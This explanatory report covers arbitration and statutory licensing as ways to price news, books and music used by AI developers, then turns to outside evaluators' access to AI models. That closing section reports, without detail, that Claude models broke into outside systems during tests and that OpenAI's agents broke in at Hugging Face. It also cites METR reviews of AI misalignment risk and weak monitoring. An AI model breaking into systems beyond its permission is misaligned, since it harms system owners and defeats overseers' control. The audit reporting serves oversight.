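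In its recommendations to the ministry, the Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence objected that the law does not require anyone to join collective licence talks or mediation, or penalise them for refusing. It thought this mattered especially for news because of the press's role in a democracy. It recommended that Denmark examine whether a final-offer model could work, "initially as a pilot scheme in the press sector", and extend it if the results were good. Both sides would have to take part in negotiations and any mediation. If those failed, each would submit its terms to an independent body, which would choose the more reasonable proposal. The model would cover licences for training AI systems. The group wanted the examination to consider how courts could review awards and how fast the procedure would be. It thought EU-wide rules would have the most effect.

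Only the Danish Media Association, the publishers' trade body, dissented on this point, because it wanted the model introduced without delay. The Danish Chamber of Commerce and Danish Industry disagreed with parts of other recommendations but not with this one. Their agreement may not mean much, since they were agreeing only to an examination.

The group's main reason, that companies can ignore mediation, supports compulsory arbitration with or without final offers. Its argument for final offers in particular is that they encourage "fair and balanced offers". The New Jersey evidence partly supports this, but the parties to a dispute over AI training could hardly predict the award, and that uncertainty would push their offers apart.

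Denmark does not appear to have introduced a final-offer bill by early December 2026. In June 2025 a member of parliament asked the government to confirm that the Australian and British models are meant to push big technology companies into licences. Engel-Schmidt (2025), replying as culture minister in *Endeligt svar på spørgsmål 122*, described both models neutrally. The government that took office in June 2026 planned to regulate the media's own use of AI, according to Kifle (2026) in *Danskene vil stanse KI-skrevne nyheter*. One recent copyright bill concerns digital imitations of people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on bill amending Copyright Act*. Another draft, discussed in Danske Medier's *Høringssvar vedr. ændring af ophavsretsloven* (2026), would change how parties challenge decisions of the Copyright Licence Tribunal, which already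 settles some licence disputes. Denmark has been more active in court. The News International's *'Tech giants must pay'* (2026) reported that Denmark was supporting Belgium in the EU's top court against Google, Meta, Spotify, Sony and the streaming service Streamz, which are challenging Belgium's rules on paying press publishers.

### The Council of Europe's version

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its assembly consists of members of national parliaments, and one of them, Mogens Jensen of Denmark, wrote its report on AI and copyright. Jensen's committee had heard from Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish publishers' collective body. As Jensen (2026) explains in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, the proposed arbitration would work like this:

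1. Either party asks the culture minister for arbitration after the other has broken off talks or refused them, or when talks look unlikely to succeed. The other party does not have to agree but must take part.
2. The minister appoints a chair, and two expert arbitrators as well if the case is of major economic or social importance.
3. The arbitrator chooses one side's proposal as a whole and cannot change it.
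4. In choosing, the arbitrator considers, among other things, what the content is worth to the platform, what it cost to produce, general social considerations and competition.
5. The authorities can enforce the award if the losing side does not comply.

Jensen calls this the Danish model, although Denmark has not adopted it. The description matches almost word for word an unsigned two-page paper in the files of the Danish parliament's Culture Committee, *Forslag til obligatorisk bindende voldgifts-model i Danmark/EU*. The covering paper, *Fri medier er en hjørnesten i det europæiske demokratiforsvar*, credits the final-offer models of Australia, Canada and Britain, and also proposes banning platforms from blocking Danish media.

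The unsigned paper gives provisional deadlines. The parties negotiate for three months, the minister sets up the panel within one month, and the parties have another month to file proposals of no more than 20 pages. The award follows within ten days. The process would take a little over five months, compared with about nine in Australia. The scheme would cover services that the EU has designated as gatekeepers or very large platforms, and the paper lists ChatGPT as an example. Denmark would therefore rely on the EU to decide which AI developers it could bring to arbitration.

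The paper would also let the ministry file its own proposal if it thinks both parties' proposals are against the public interest, a power that Jensen leaves out. A neutral third proposal can help, as in Iowa, but here the ministry also appoints the arbitrators, so a losing company would have good grounds to complain. The deadlines conflict too, because the ministry has ten working days to file and the arbitrator has to decide within ten days of receiving the parties' proposals.

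A more serious problem is that the Danish wording lets either party start the arbitration, whereas in Australia only the publisher can. A newspaper that refused to license its archive to an AI developer would count as refusing negotiations, so the developer could ask the minister for an arbitrator and force the newspaper to take part. Publishers who supported the model probably did not intend this.

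The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026), a resolution adopted on 23 April, calls on member states to introduce compulsory final-offer arbitration at the request of one negotiating party, and so repeats the problem. It omits the list of factors and the rules on appointing arbitrators, and it does not bind any government. Jensen supports the proposal by claiming that Australia's model brought Meta and Google to the negotiating table. It did so in 2021, but the effect did not last.

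### Britain's last resort

Under Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024), a publisher cannot start an arbitration. The competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decides whether to use final offers, and it also chooses between them. The section headed *Power to adopt final offer mechanism* allows this only at the end of a long sequence:

1. The CMA designates a company as having strategic market status, meaning lasting market power, in a particular digital activity.
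2. It imposes a requirement on the company to trade on fair and reasonable terms.
3. The company breaches that requirement, and the CMA makes an enforcement order.
4. The company breaches the order by failing to agree fair and reasonable payment terms with, for example, a publisher.
5. The CMA concludes that none of its other powers over digital markets could deal with the breach in a reasonable time.

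The CMA can then require the company to submit payment terms and invite the publisher to do the same. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, it can demand information from either side, share it between them, and deal with several publishers in one case. It normally has six months from its opening notice to impose one side's terms. If only one side submits terms, the CMA can impose those. The mechanism applies only to future transactions and the future performance of existing ones, so it could not make a developer pay for training that has already happened.

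Britain's Competition and Markets Authority designated Google in general search in October 2025. The authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI search features and other AI products, both for training and for answering questions. If publishers do so, Google may not demote their articles in ordinary search results. It must also tell publishers how often their articles appear in AI search features and how often users click on them. Google does not have to remove articles from models it has already trained. Most of these duties were due to take effect in early December 2026, and controls for single pages are due in March 2027.

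The requirement sets no price. The CMA imposed it under its powers to stop a company tying products together and to make it provide clear information and choices, not under its power to demand fair and reasonable terms. The CMA therefore could not call for final offers even if Google broke every part of the requirement. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA replied that it would first see whether the controls help publishers get paid, and would bring forward further measures "if needed". The June requirement took about ten months from the published proposal to its start date. If a fair-terms requirement took as long, a publisher would have to wait those ten months, then for two breaches, an enforcement order and a final-offer process of up to six months.

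| | Danish model | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Either party | Only the regulator |
| When | Talks have failed or one side has refused them | The company has breached an order on payment terms |
| Who decides | Arbitrators appointed by the culture minister | The regulator |
| Disclosure before offers | No separate step | The regulator can order it |
| If one side files nothing | Fines, but no rule on who wins | The regulator can impose the other side's terms |

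The controls should still affect prices, because they change what a publisher loses by refusing. Suppose links in Google's search results are worth £5m a year to a newspaper and AI summaries cost it £1m in lost visits. If the newspaper could keep its articles out of the summaries only by leaving search, it would lose the £5m, so it would not refuse. With the controls, it can refuse and keep the links. But it may not get the £1m back, because Google can write a summary from other newspapers' articles and readers may still not click. Google will have little reason to pay any one newspaper unless many withhold their articles at once. Several publishers told the CMA that they might not feel able to opt out of a feature so prominent at the top of the results page.

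### What a publisher can charge for

A publisher can charge a developer a licence fee only for uses that require permission. In the EU, the need for permission probably depends on whether the developer uses the articles to answer questions or to train a model. The main case is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher claims that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles and that Google trained on them. The court has not yet ruled, but its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, published a non-binding opinion in November 2026.

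Szpunar (2026) argues in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that a chatbot makes an "online use" of articles when it retrieves them from the web to answer a question, but that training is not an online use. EU law has given press publishers a right over online uses since 2019. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concludes that chatbot answers may infringe this right in certain circumstances. The right lasts two years and does not cover links or very short excerpts, as heise online's *ECJ ruling on ancillary copyright* explains, so an old archive would fall outside it.

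Szpunar accepts that training involves copying, so ordinary copyright still applies. But the EU has an exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) that allows the copying unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Szpunar found that allowing training under this exception would not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm their owners. On that view, a publisher could charge little or nothing for training unless it had properly opted out. The Danish expert group considers the opt-out system far from satisfactory in practice and wants consent to become the rule if the system does not improve by the end of 2026.

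National courts have not settled whether the exception covers AI training. Jensen reports that a Hamburg court applied it to copying for AI training data, while a Munich court held that a model's memorisation of song lyrics infringes copyright and that no exception covers it. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 to recommend that developers pay fairly for protected work, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU calls for fair pay for creators* (2026). The Council of Europe resolution would have each country declare that the exception does not apply to AI training. An EU member probably could not do that alone, because the exception comes from an EU directive.

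Until the law is clear, arbitrators setting a fee for AI training are likely to split into the same two camps that made final offers unstable in the licence dispute.

For uses that do need permission, the EU's top court has accepted something close to compulsory arbitration. Italy requires platforms to negotiate with press publishers, and if they don't agree, the communications regulator, AGCOM, sets the payment. Meta challenged the system, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) held in May that such a system is compatible with EU law as long as the payment is for permission to use the articles. Platforms may also have to hand over the data needed to calculate the payment and keep the publisher's articles visible during the talks.

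The court's conditions limit the Danish model in two ways. Publishers must be free to refuse permission, so a law that let a developer force a newspaper to license its articles would probably fail. And a platform that does not use the articles cannot be made to pay, so it could avoid payment by blocking news, as Meta did in Canada. The must-carry duties that Jensen suggests for platforms that block news could address this, but they would raise their own legal questions.

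Commentators disagree about whether publishers are in a position to use such rights. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar relies on publishers being able to bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, by contrast, worries that an unclear legal description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI.

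### Showing what the developer used

The publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles, and Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training partly for that reason. Most publishers would have the same difficulty.

The Danish expert group proposes that developers disclose the title or identifier of each work they used, where and when they collected it, and how they got lawful access. Developers could instead let owners search the training data. If a developer does neither within a reasonable time, the law would presume that it used the owner's work unless the developer proves otherwise. The business groups would apply this presumption only to developers that break the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act, while the Danish Media Association would apply it to all developers. Jensen's report and a bill by French senators contain similar presumptions.

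A presumption helps to establish that the publisher has a claim, but not how much the claim is worth. Suppose a newspaper has 200,000 articles and the developer cannot prove that it did not use them. The arbitrator still doesn't know whether the developer used all of them or a few hundred, or how much worse the model would be without them. An arbitrator might treat the missing evidence as a reason to favour the publisher's offer, but that would penalise the developer for secrecy more than it would price the articles.

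Evidence is easier to find when a chatbot retrieves articles to answer questions. The developer's logs can record which articles the chatbot fetched and how often, and the answers often cite them. Google now has to give British publishers the kind of figures that both sides could use to set a price. The EU court accepted Italy's rule that platforms must share data because only the platforms know how much revenue the articles bring in.

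The timing of disclosure also matters. The British regulator can obtain the logs and pass information to the other side before anyone makes an offer. The unsigned Danish paper has no such step and makes the exchange of information one of the subjects of the parties' proposals. A publisher would therefore have to name a fee without knowing how much the developer used its work, like the less-informed side in the Alabama experiment.

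### What thin comparables do to the offers

The example of the licence dispute assumed that both sides expected the arbitrator's preferred award to be about $10m, with a standard deviation of $2m. Awards in the first AI cases would be harder to predict. Developers' existing licences are mostly private contracts, and they may cover several uses for one price. The factors in the Danish model don't include comparable deals and could support very different awards. If an archive cost $15m to produce but is worth $5m to the developer, an arbitrator could defend either figure.

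Suppose that the standard deviation is $6m instead. By the same formula as before, the offers are about $2.5m and $17.5m:

| Standard deviation | Developer's offer | Publisher's ask | Average gap between the award and the arbitrator's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $8.75m | $11.25m | $0.7m |
| $2m | $7.5m | $12.5m | $1.3m |
| $6m | $2.5m | $17.5m | $3.9m |

The publisher's ask is now seven times the developer's offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them. (A bell curve this wide gives a 5% chance that the arbitrator prefers a negative fee. Counting those cases as zero barely changes the results.)

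This is worse for a small publisher than the symmetrical offers suggest. In the licence dispute between a cautious publisher and a risk-neutral developer, the publisher would have accepted $8.9m to avoid the hearing. With a standard deviation of $6m, the developer offers nothing, and the publisher is so worried about getting nothing that it asks for only about $6.5m. The publisher wins 87% of the time, but the average fee is $5.7m, and it would accept as little as $3.6m to avoid the hearing. Any settlement that both sides prefer to arbitration would therefore be between $3.6m and $5.7m, although the arbitrator's median is $10m. With an equally unpredictable conventional arbitrator, the publisher's minimum would be somewhat better, at about $4.5m.

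Supporters of final-offer arbitration would answer that the threat of arbitration matters more than the awards, as it did in Australia in 2021. But this threat leads to settlements at about half of what an arbitrator would consider right, or less. That might still be good for a publisher that would otherwise get nothing, and a large newspaper group that could withstand losing in arbitration would do better.

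Final-offer awards are also slow to relieve the shortage of comparable prices. If the first arbitrator awards $17.5m, the next publisher and developer learn only that the arbitrator's own estimate of the fee was above $10m, whereas if a conventional arbitrator awards $13m, they learn the estimate itself. A lawmaker could reduce the problem by requiring final-offer arbitrators to publish their reasons and their estimates. It would probably be better still to use conventional arbitration for the first few years and switch to final offers once the parties have prices to argue from.

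### Bargaining together

Collective bargaining spares a local paper the cost of hiring its own lawyers and experts. It also stops the developer from replacing one publisher's articles with another's, as long as all the publishers withhold theirs.

Bargaining together does not reduce the uncertainty, though. Suppose 20 publishers like the one above bring a single case. Their joint ask is $350m, the developer offers $50m, and each publisher faces an even chance of $17.5m or $2.5m if none of them minds risk. To spread the risk, they would have to bring 20 separate cases before independent arbitrators and share the proceeds. Each would then receive about $10m, with a standard deviation of about $1.7m. In practice the arbitrators would follow each other's awards, so the reduction in risk would be smaller, and the publishers would pay for 20 hearings.

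A single case for a whole country also gives the developer more reason to leave, because dropping all Danish news would save it more in fees than dropping one newspaper.

The Danish model relies on fines to stop developers from ignoring the arbitration. The fines could reach 10% of a company's turnover in Denmark, but a developer that earned $80m a year there would face at most $8m, less than half of the $17.5m the publisher asked for. The model would be harder to evade with the Australian rule, under which the panel normally accepts one side's offer if the other files nothing. Even then, a Danish award would be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Denmark.

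### Search answers and training

Final-offer arbitration suits payments for search answers much better than payments for training. When a chatbot retrieves news, the publisher probably has a right to refuse, the logs record what the developer used, and the developer needs new articles every day. The two sides will negotiate again, so early awards will help to settle later disputes. An arbitrator could choose between the two sides' proposed rates for each thousand answers that draw on the publisher's articles. A rate would leave both sides less exposed than a lump sum if they misjudged how much the articles would be used.

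When a developer trains a model on a publisher's articles, the publisher may have no right to payment and no evidence of the use, and the developer does not need the articles again after training. A model also learns from millions of works, so pricing them in separate arbitrations that each choose between two offers makes little sense. A tribunal or committee would avoid most of those arbitrations by setting a single rate for a whole class of works.

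## Prices set by a tribunal or committee: India's proposed AI licence and music royalties

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a single AI training rate for a whole class of works, and American tribunals have set such rates for music for decades. Like a conventional arbitrator, a rate-setting body hears the parties and may choose any figure. But its figure binds a whole market, including owners who took no part in the case.

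### India's blanket licence

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade appointed the committee, which published its working paper on 8 December 2025. It proposed that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and that owners could not withhold their works. Lawyers call this a compulsory licence, because the owner cannot refuse, and a blanket licence, because it covers every work at once. Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025) explains how the money would reach the owners:

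1. A government-appointed committee sets the royalty as a percentage of the global gross revenue from each AI system. Its members are officials, lawyers and technical and industry experts, along with representatives of owners and developers. It revises the rate every three years, and either side can challenge it in court.
2. The developer files a summary of its training data with a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. Once it has put the system on the market, it pays the royalty every year.
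3. The collective divides the money between classes of work, such as news and music, according to how much of each the developer disclosed.
4. One collecting society for each class pays the owners who have registered their works, whether or not they are members.

The committee rejected a free exception for AI training because it would leave creators unpaid, and it rejected individual licences because there are too many owners to negotiate with. It also rejected voluntary collective licensing because a large collecting society could refuse a licence or demand an excessive price. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, sat on the committee and dissented.

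The committee did not propose a percentage. Suppose the rate is 1% and a developer earns $20bn a year worldwide, so it pays $200m. If news makes up a tenth of the training data the developer disclosed, news publishers share $20m, and if they have registered five million articles, each article earns $4. A newspaper with 200,000 articles would get $800,000, a useful income, but a freelance writer with 50 articles would get $200. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, predicts that most payments would be too small to encourage anyone to write.

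Basing the royalty on global revenue is harder to defend. If the same developer earned 3% of its revenue in India, or $600m, the royalty would take a third of its Indian revenue. Leaving India might then be cheaper than paying. If 20 countries charged the same rate, they would together take 20% of the developer's worldwide revenue. A charge on Indian revenue would avoid both problems but raise only $6m in this example, or 12 cents an article.

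The licence would also apply to past training, which the British final-offer power cannot cover. The Cyril Shroff Centre objects that the rule on lawful access would apply only to future training. A developer that had trained on pirated books could therefore pay the royalty and avoid liability for that training.

Developers could not use the licence to get past paywalls, according to Fox Mandal's *AI training hybrid model of statutory licensing on the anvil*. A paywall would therefore be the closest an owner could come to refusing, and the Cyril Shroff Centre expects that more owners would put them up, to the public's detriment. But a paywall might offer little protection if a developer could buy one subscription at the reader's price and then train on the content under the licence.

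### A court ruling and a missing paper

The government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026, as Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reported. A second paper, on copyright in what AI systems produce, was due that month. In October it still did not exist, and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). A senior official had said at the start that changing the law could take up to three years.

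A Delhi High Court ruling undermined one of the reasons for the proposal. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and on 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continued. He provisionally found that the training was fair dealing, an exception that covers private use and research. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* quotes the judge's view that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from many sources. That is a good argument against thousands of separate licences, but it doesn't show that training should be free, because a blanket licence would replace them with one.

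If the ruling stands, Parliament could still impose a royalty, but it would be charging for something the law already allows. Banerjee (2026), writing for the consumer group CUTS International in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, had criticised the committee for designing a payment scheme before anyone had settled whether training infringes copyright. Banerjee would let copyright owners and developers agree their own prices, with standard contracts and specialised arbitration or mediation for disputes.

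The court held that Indian copyright law applied to OpenAI's training because the company had accessed ANI's articles from India. OpenAI challenged this on 21 November, arguing that the training took place on servers abroad. Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) gave 5 December as the appeal hearing date. If OpenAI wins, a copyright-based licence might bind only developers that train in India, many of them Indian start-ups, while their largest foreign competitors pay nothing. India could instead charge every developer that sells there, as Australia does with its levy on platforms.

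### Europe's Parliament and its own study

The European Parliament has received advice similar to the Indian committee's. A study for its legal affairs committee combined evidence from earlier digital markets with an economic model of who gains and loses under different rules. It favoured a statutory licence for AI training, under which the law would grant permission and require payment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*. A separate 2025 study for the Parliament had also recommended a statutory payment to creators, through a collective licence or a levy on what AI systems produce, according to Global Legal Post's *‘Blistering’ EU report calls for copyright reform*.

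The committee's members disagreed. On 28 January 2026 they voted 17 to 3, with two abstentions, for a report calling for any use of creators' work to be "subject to their authorisation and duly remunerated" (Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* gives the count). The report rejected a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat-rate payment (European Parliament, *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*). The full Parliament kept that position in its March resolution.

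The vote did not reject every kind of statutory licence, since such a licence doesn't have to be global or charge a flat rate. The disagreement is about permission, because the study looked for the rule with the best overall economic results, while the members wanted owners to be able to refuse. An EU law modelled on India's would also have to take account of the Court of Justice's condition that press publishers must be free to refuse.

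### How American judges price a song

Internet radio services in the United States can play any commercial recording without asking, provided that they pay a rate set by three Copyright Royalty Judges. In January 2014 the judges began a case, known as Web IV, to set the rates for 2016 to 2020. SoundExchange, which collects for record labels and performers, asked for five times what the broadcaster iHeartMedia offered. These were the proposals for free services in 2016, and what the judges decided:

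| | Rate per 1,000 plays |
|---|---|
| SoundExchange | $2.50 |
| Sirius XM | $1.60 |
| Pandora | $1.10 |
| iHeartMedia | $0.50 |
| The judges' rate | $1.70 |

The law required the judges to find the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed. Like an arbitrator, they looked for comparable deals. SoundExchange relied on the labels' contracts with on-demand services such as Spotify. Pandora relied on its own deal with a group of independent labels, which had accepted a lower rate in return for more plays. The judges thought the on-demand prices were too high because the three major labels hardly competed with one another, so for subscription radio they cut a comparable price of $2.50 by 12%, to $2.20. They used the Pandora deal and a similar iHeartMedia deal to set the lower rate for free services.

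Final-offer arbitration would have given very different results on the same evidence. Against iHeartMedia's $0.50, the judges' $1.70 is nearer to SoundExchange's $2.50, so every free service would have paid $2.50. Against Pandora's $1.10, it is nearer to Pandora's figure, so they would all have paid $1.10. The parties would have filed more moderate figures if they had expected such a rule, but the rate for a whole industry would still have depended on whose offer stood against SoundExchange's. (SoundExchange and Pandora also proposed a minimum share of revenue, which this comparison leaves out.)

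The judges issued their decision in December 2015, almost two years after they opened the case, and an appeal court upheld it in 2018. A case about songwriters' streaming royalties took far longer. It began in January 2016 and was meant to set rates for 2018 to 2022. The judges raised the main rate in steps from 10.5% of a service's revenue to 15.1%. In 2020 an appeal court sent the decision back, partly because the judges had adopted a rate structure without giving the parties fair notice of it. The final version came out in August 2023, seven months after the period ended, and the services had to recalculate five years of payments. A final-offer arbitrator can't surprise the parties with a new rate structure, since the award is always one that a party proposed.

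India already has a music royalty rate set by a tribunal. In 2010 its Copyright Board ordered FM radio stations to pay 2% of their net advertising revenue for recorded music. *Economic value of music for FM radio in India* (2024), from the record labels' trade body, Indian Music Industry, says the rate distorts the market and asks for 7.5% of gross revenue. The labels also complain that the order bound some of them while others negotiated separately, which suggests that a tribunal's rate makes prices consistent only if it covers everyone.

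### What the Bartz settlement priced

Litigation has produced the best-known price for books used in AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning purchased books were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He then let the case proceed on behalf of a class of copyright owners, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn for about 480,000 books. The case settled in a little over a year, faster than either American music case.

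The settlement total is about $3,000 a book. *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (Lou, 2026) puts the lawyers' share at about 20%, which would leave roughly $2,400. For ordinary trade books, the default split was equal, about $1,200 each for author and publisher. The settlement bound every owner in the class who did not opt out, but paid only those who filed a claim. It covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines, a small part of the millions that Anthropic had downloaded.

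Lou argues that the settlement sets a benchmark price and shows that a market for training licences exists. That could help copyright owners in later cases, because American courts ask whether an unlicensed use harms the market for a work. But the settlement is better evidence that developers can pay than of what training is worth, because owners of registered works can claim statutory damages, normally between $750 and $150,000 a work, without proving their losses. For 480,000 books the range is $360m to $72bn. Anthropic paid four times the minimum to avoid the risk of a ruinous award.

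It could have bought second-hand copies for a few dollars each and scanned them, which the same judge had found lawful. The settlement also gave it no licence for future training, and it had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. Permission can still be worth thousands of dollars for some books. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training licence with a technology company, and authors could refuse.

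A newspaper might still try to use the $3,000 as a comparable price. For a book of 100,000 words, that is three cents a word, which would come to $24 for an 800-word article and $4.8m for an archive of 200,000 such articles. An arbitrator who accepted this would be charging the developer for piracy even if its crawler had only read articles that the newspaper published openly.

### One rate or thousands of awards

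A tribunal is slow, but one decision can cover many works. The Web IV judges took two years to set prices for every recording on internet radio for five years, while Australia's news code allows about nine months to set the price of one publisher's articles for two years. Final-offer arbitration can handle large numbers of disputes, as the American medical cases show, but the results there depend heavily on which company arbitrates. Separate tribunals can disagree too. Federal judges in Manhattan set the fees for ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American collecting societies for songwriters, when either society cannot agree with a service. One judge set Pandora's rate for ASCAP at 1.85% of revenue in 2014, and the next year another set its rate for BMI at 2.5%.

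Once a tribunal has published a rate and its reasons, the parties can use them as a starting point for bargaining. In the summer of 2022 the royalty judges confirmed the 15.1% rate for streaming. About two months later, representatives of the songwriters and the streaming services agreed on rates for the next five years, rising from 15.1% to 15.35%. The parties to the first AI case would have no earlier rate to start from, so the case would probably be long and hard fought. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the Indian plan, predicts court challenges in which owners compare the committee's rate with what they could have earned in a free market.

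A developer with a blanket licence can go on training while it contests the rate, so delay hurts the owners more. Legislators could fix this by requiring interim payments. Extreme proposals are less of a problem than in conventional two-party arbitration, as long as the tribunal relies on evidence and gives the proposals little weight. The $1.70 rate in Web IV, for example, came from adjusted contracts, not from the middle of the range of proposals.

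Comparable private deals would become less useful as evidence over time, however. No developer will pay much more than the compulsory rate for permission to train, because it can use the licence even if the owner refuses a deal. After a few years, private deals would mostly reflect the committee's last rate, and a committee that used them to set the next one would be relying on its own earlier decision. American music tribunals already face this difficulty. Under a final-offer scheme that leaves owners free to refuse, some deals would still show what a developer will pay without compulsion.

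A blanket licence helps scattered owners more than organised ones, because the right to refuse gives owners more bargaining power when many of them refuse together. A single novelist who withholds a book gets nothing, and the developer hardly notices, so almost any compulsory payment leaves the novelist better off financially. A society that controls most of a country's news can cause the developer real trouble by withholding it. The Indian committee saw that power as a reason to make licensing compulsory, but it is also the main thing that would let news publishers negotiate a good price.

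The blanket licence would not help owners who do not want money. *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, objects that developers could use open-source software without following its authors' conditions, such as sharing any improvements. The Cyril Shroff Centre suggests letting owners opt out of the licence. Fewer would probably opt out than under Europe's unpaid exception, because they would give up their royalties, so developers would lose less data.

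## Outside auditors' access to AI models

Before an outside evaluator can test an AI developer's models, the two sides have to agree on how deeply the evaluator may examine them and for how long, which versions it may test, what it must keep confidential, what it may publish, and who pays. Disagreements over several of these terms became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices.

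### METR and Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It sometimes does a limited kind of audit, judging whether the evidence in a developer's report on the risks of its own models supports the conclusion. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the claim anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

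In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a later report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They considered whether models that pursue goals their developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic showed them an internal version of the report with examples withheld from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did not cut anything.

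Anthropic says it withholds evidence because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposed giving evaluators deep access instead and having them publish their conclusions. The company gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

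In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

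On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. According to the letter, Anthropic broadly accepts METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that, with substantial uncertainty, most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

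Anthropic cut nothing from a review based on one document, but it cut most of the key evidence from a review based on wide access. An auditor with wider access sees more secrets, so there is more that it cannot publish.

Giving an auditor deep access can reveal problems even before the audit starts. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of its Claude models breaking into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth case in it.

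### OpenAI's dismissals and its pilot

At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

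The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired dispute the company's account of their dismissals. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported for the Associated Press that Korbak was told the reason was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

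OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can have permission to talk to an auditor and still break a rule about what to share. Auditors rely on staff to tell them where to look, and employees who think they could be fired for talking to METR will say less. An arbitrator who granted an auditor documents and computing time would also have to specify which staff may speak to the auditor, and about what.

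Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for one of the four audits:

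| Issue | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Depth | The models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant anything more |
| Time | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Model versions | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Confidentiality | OpenAI approves the staff and can ask for redactions of non-public information |
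| Publication | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
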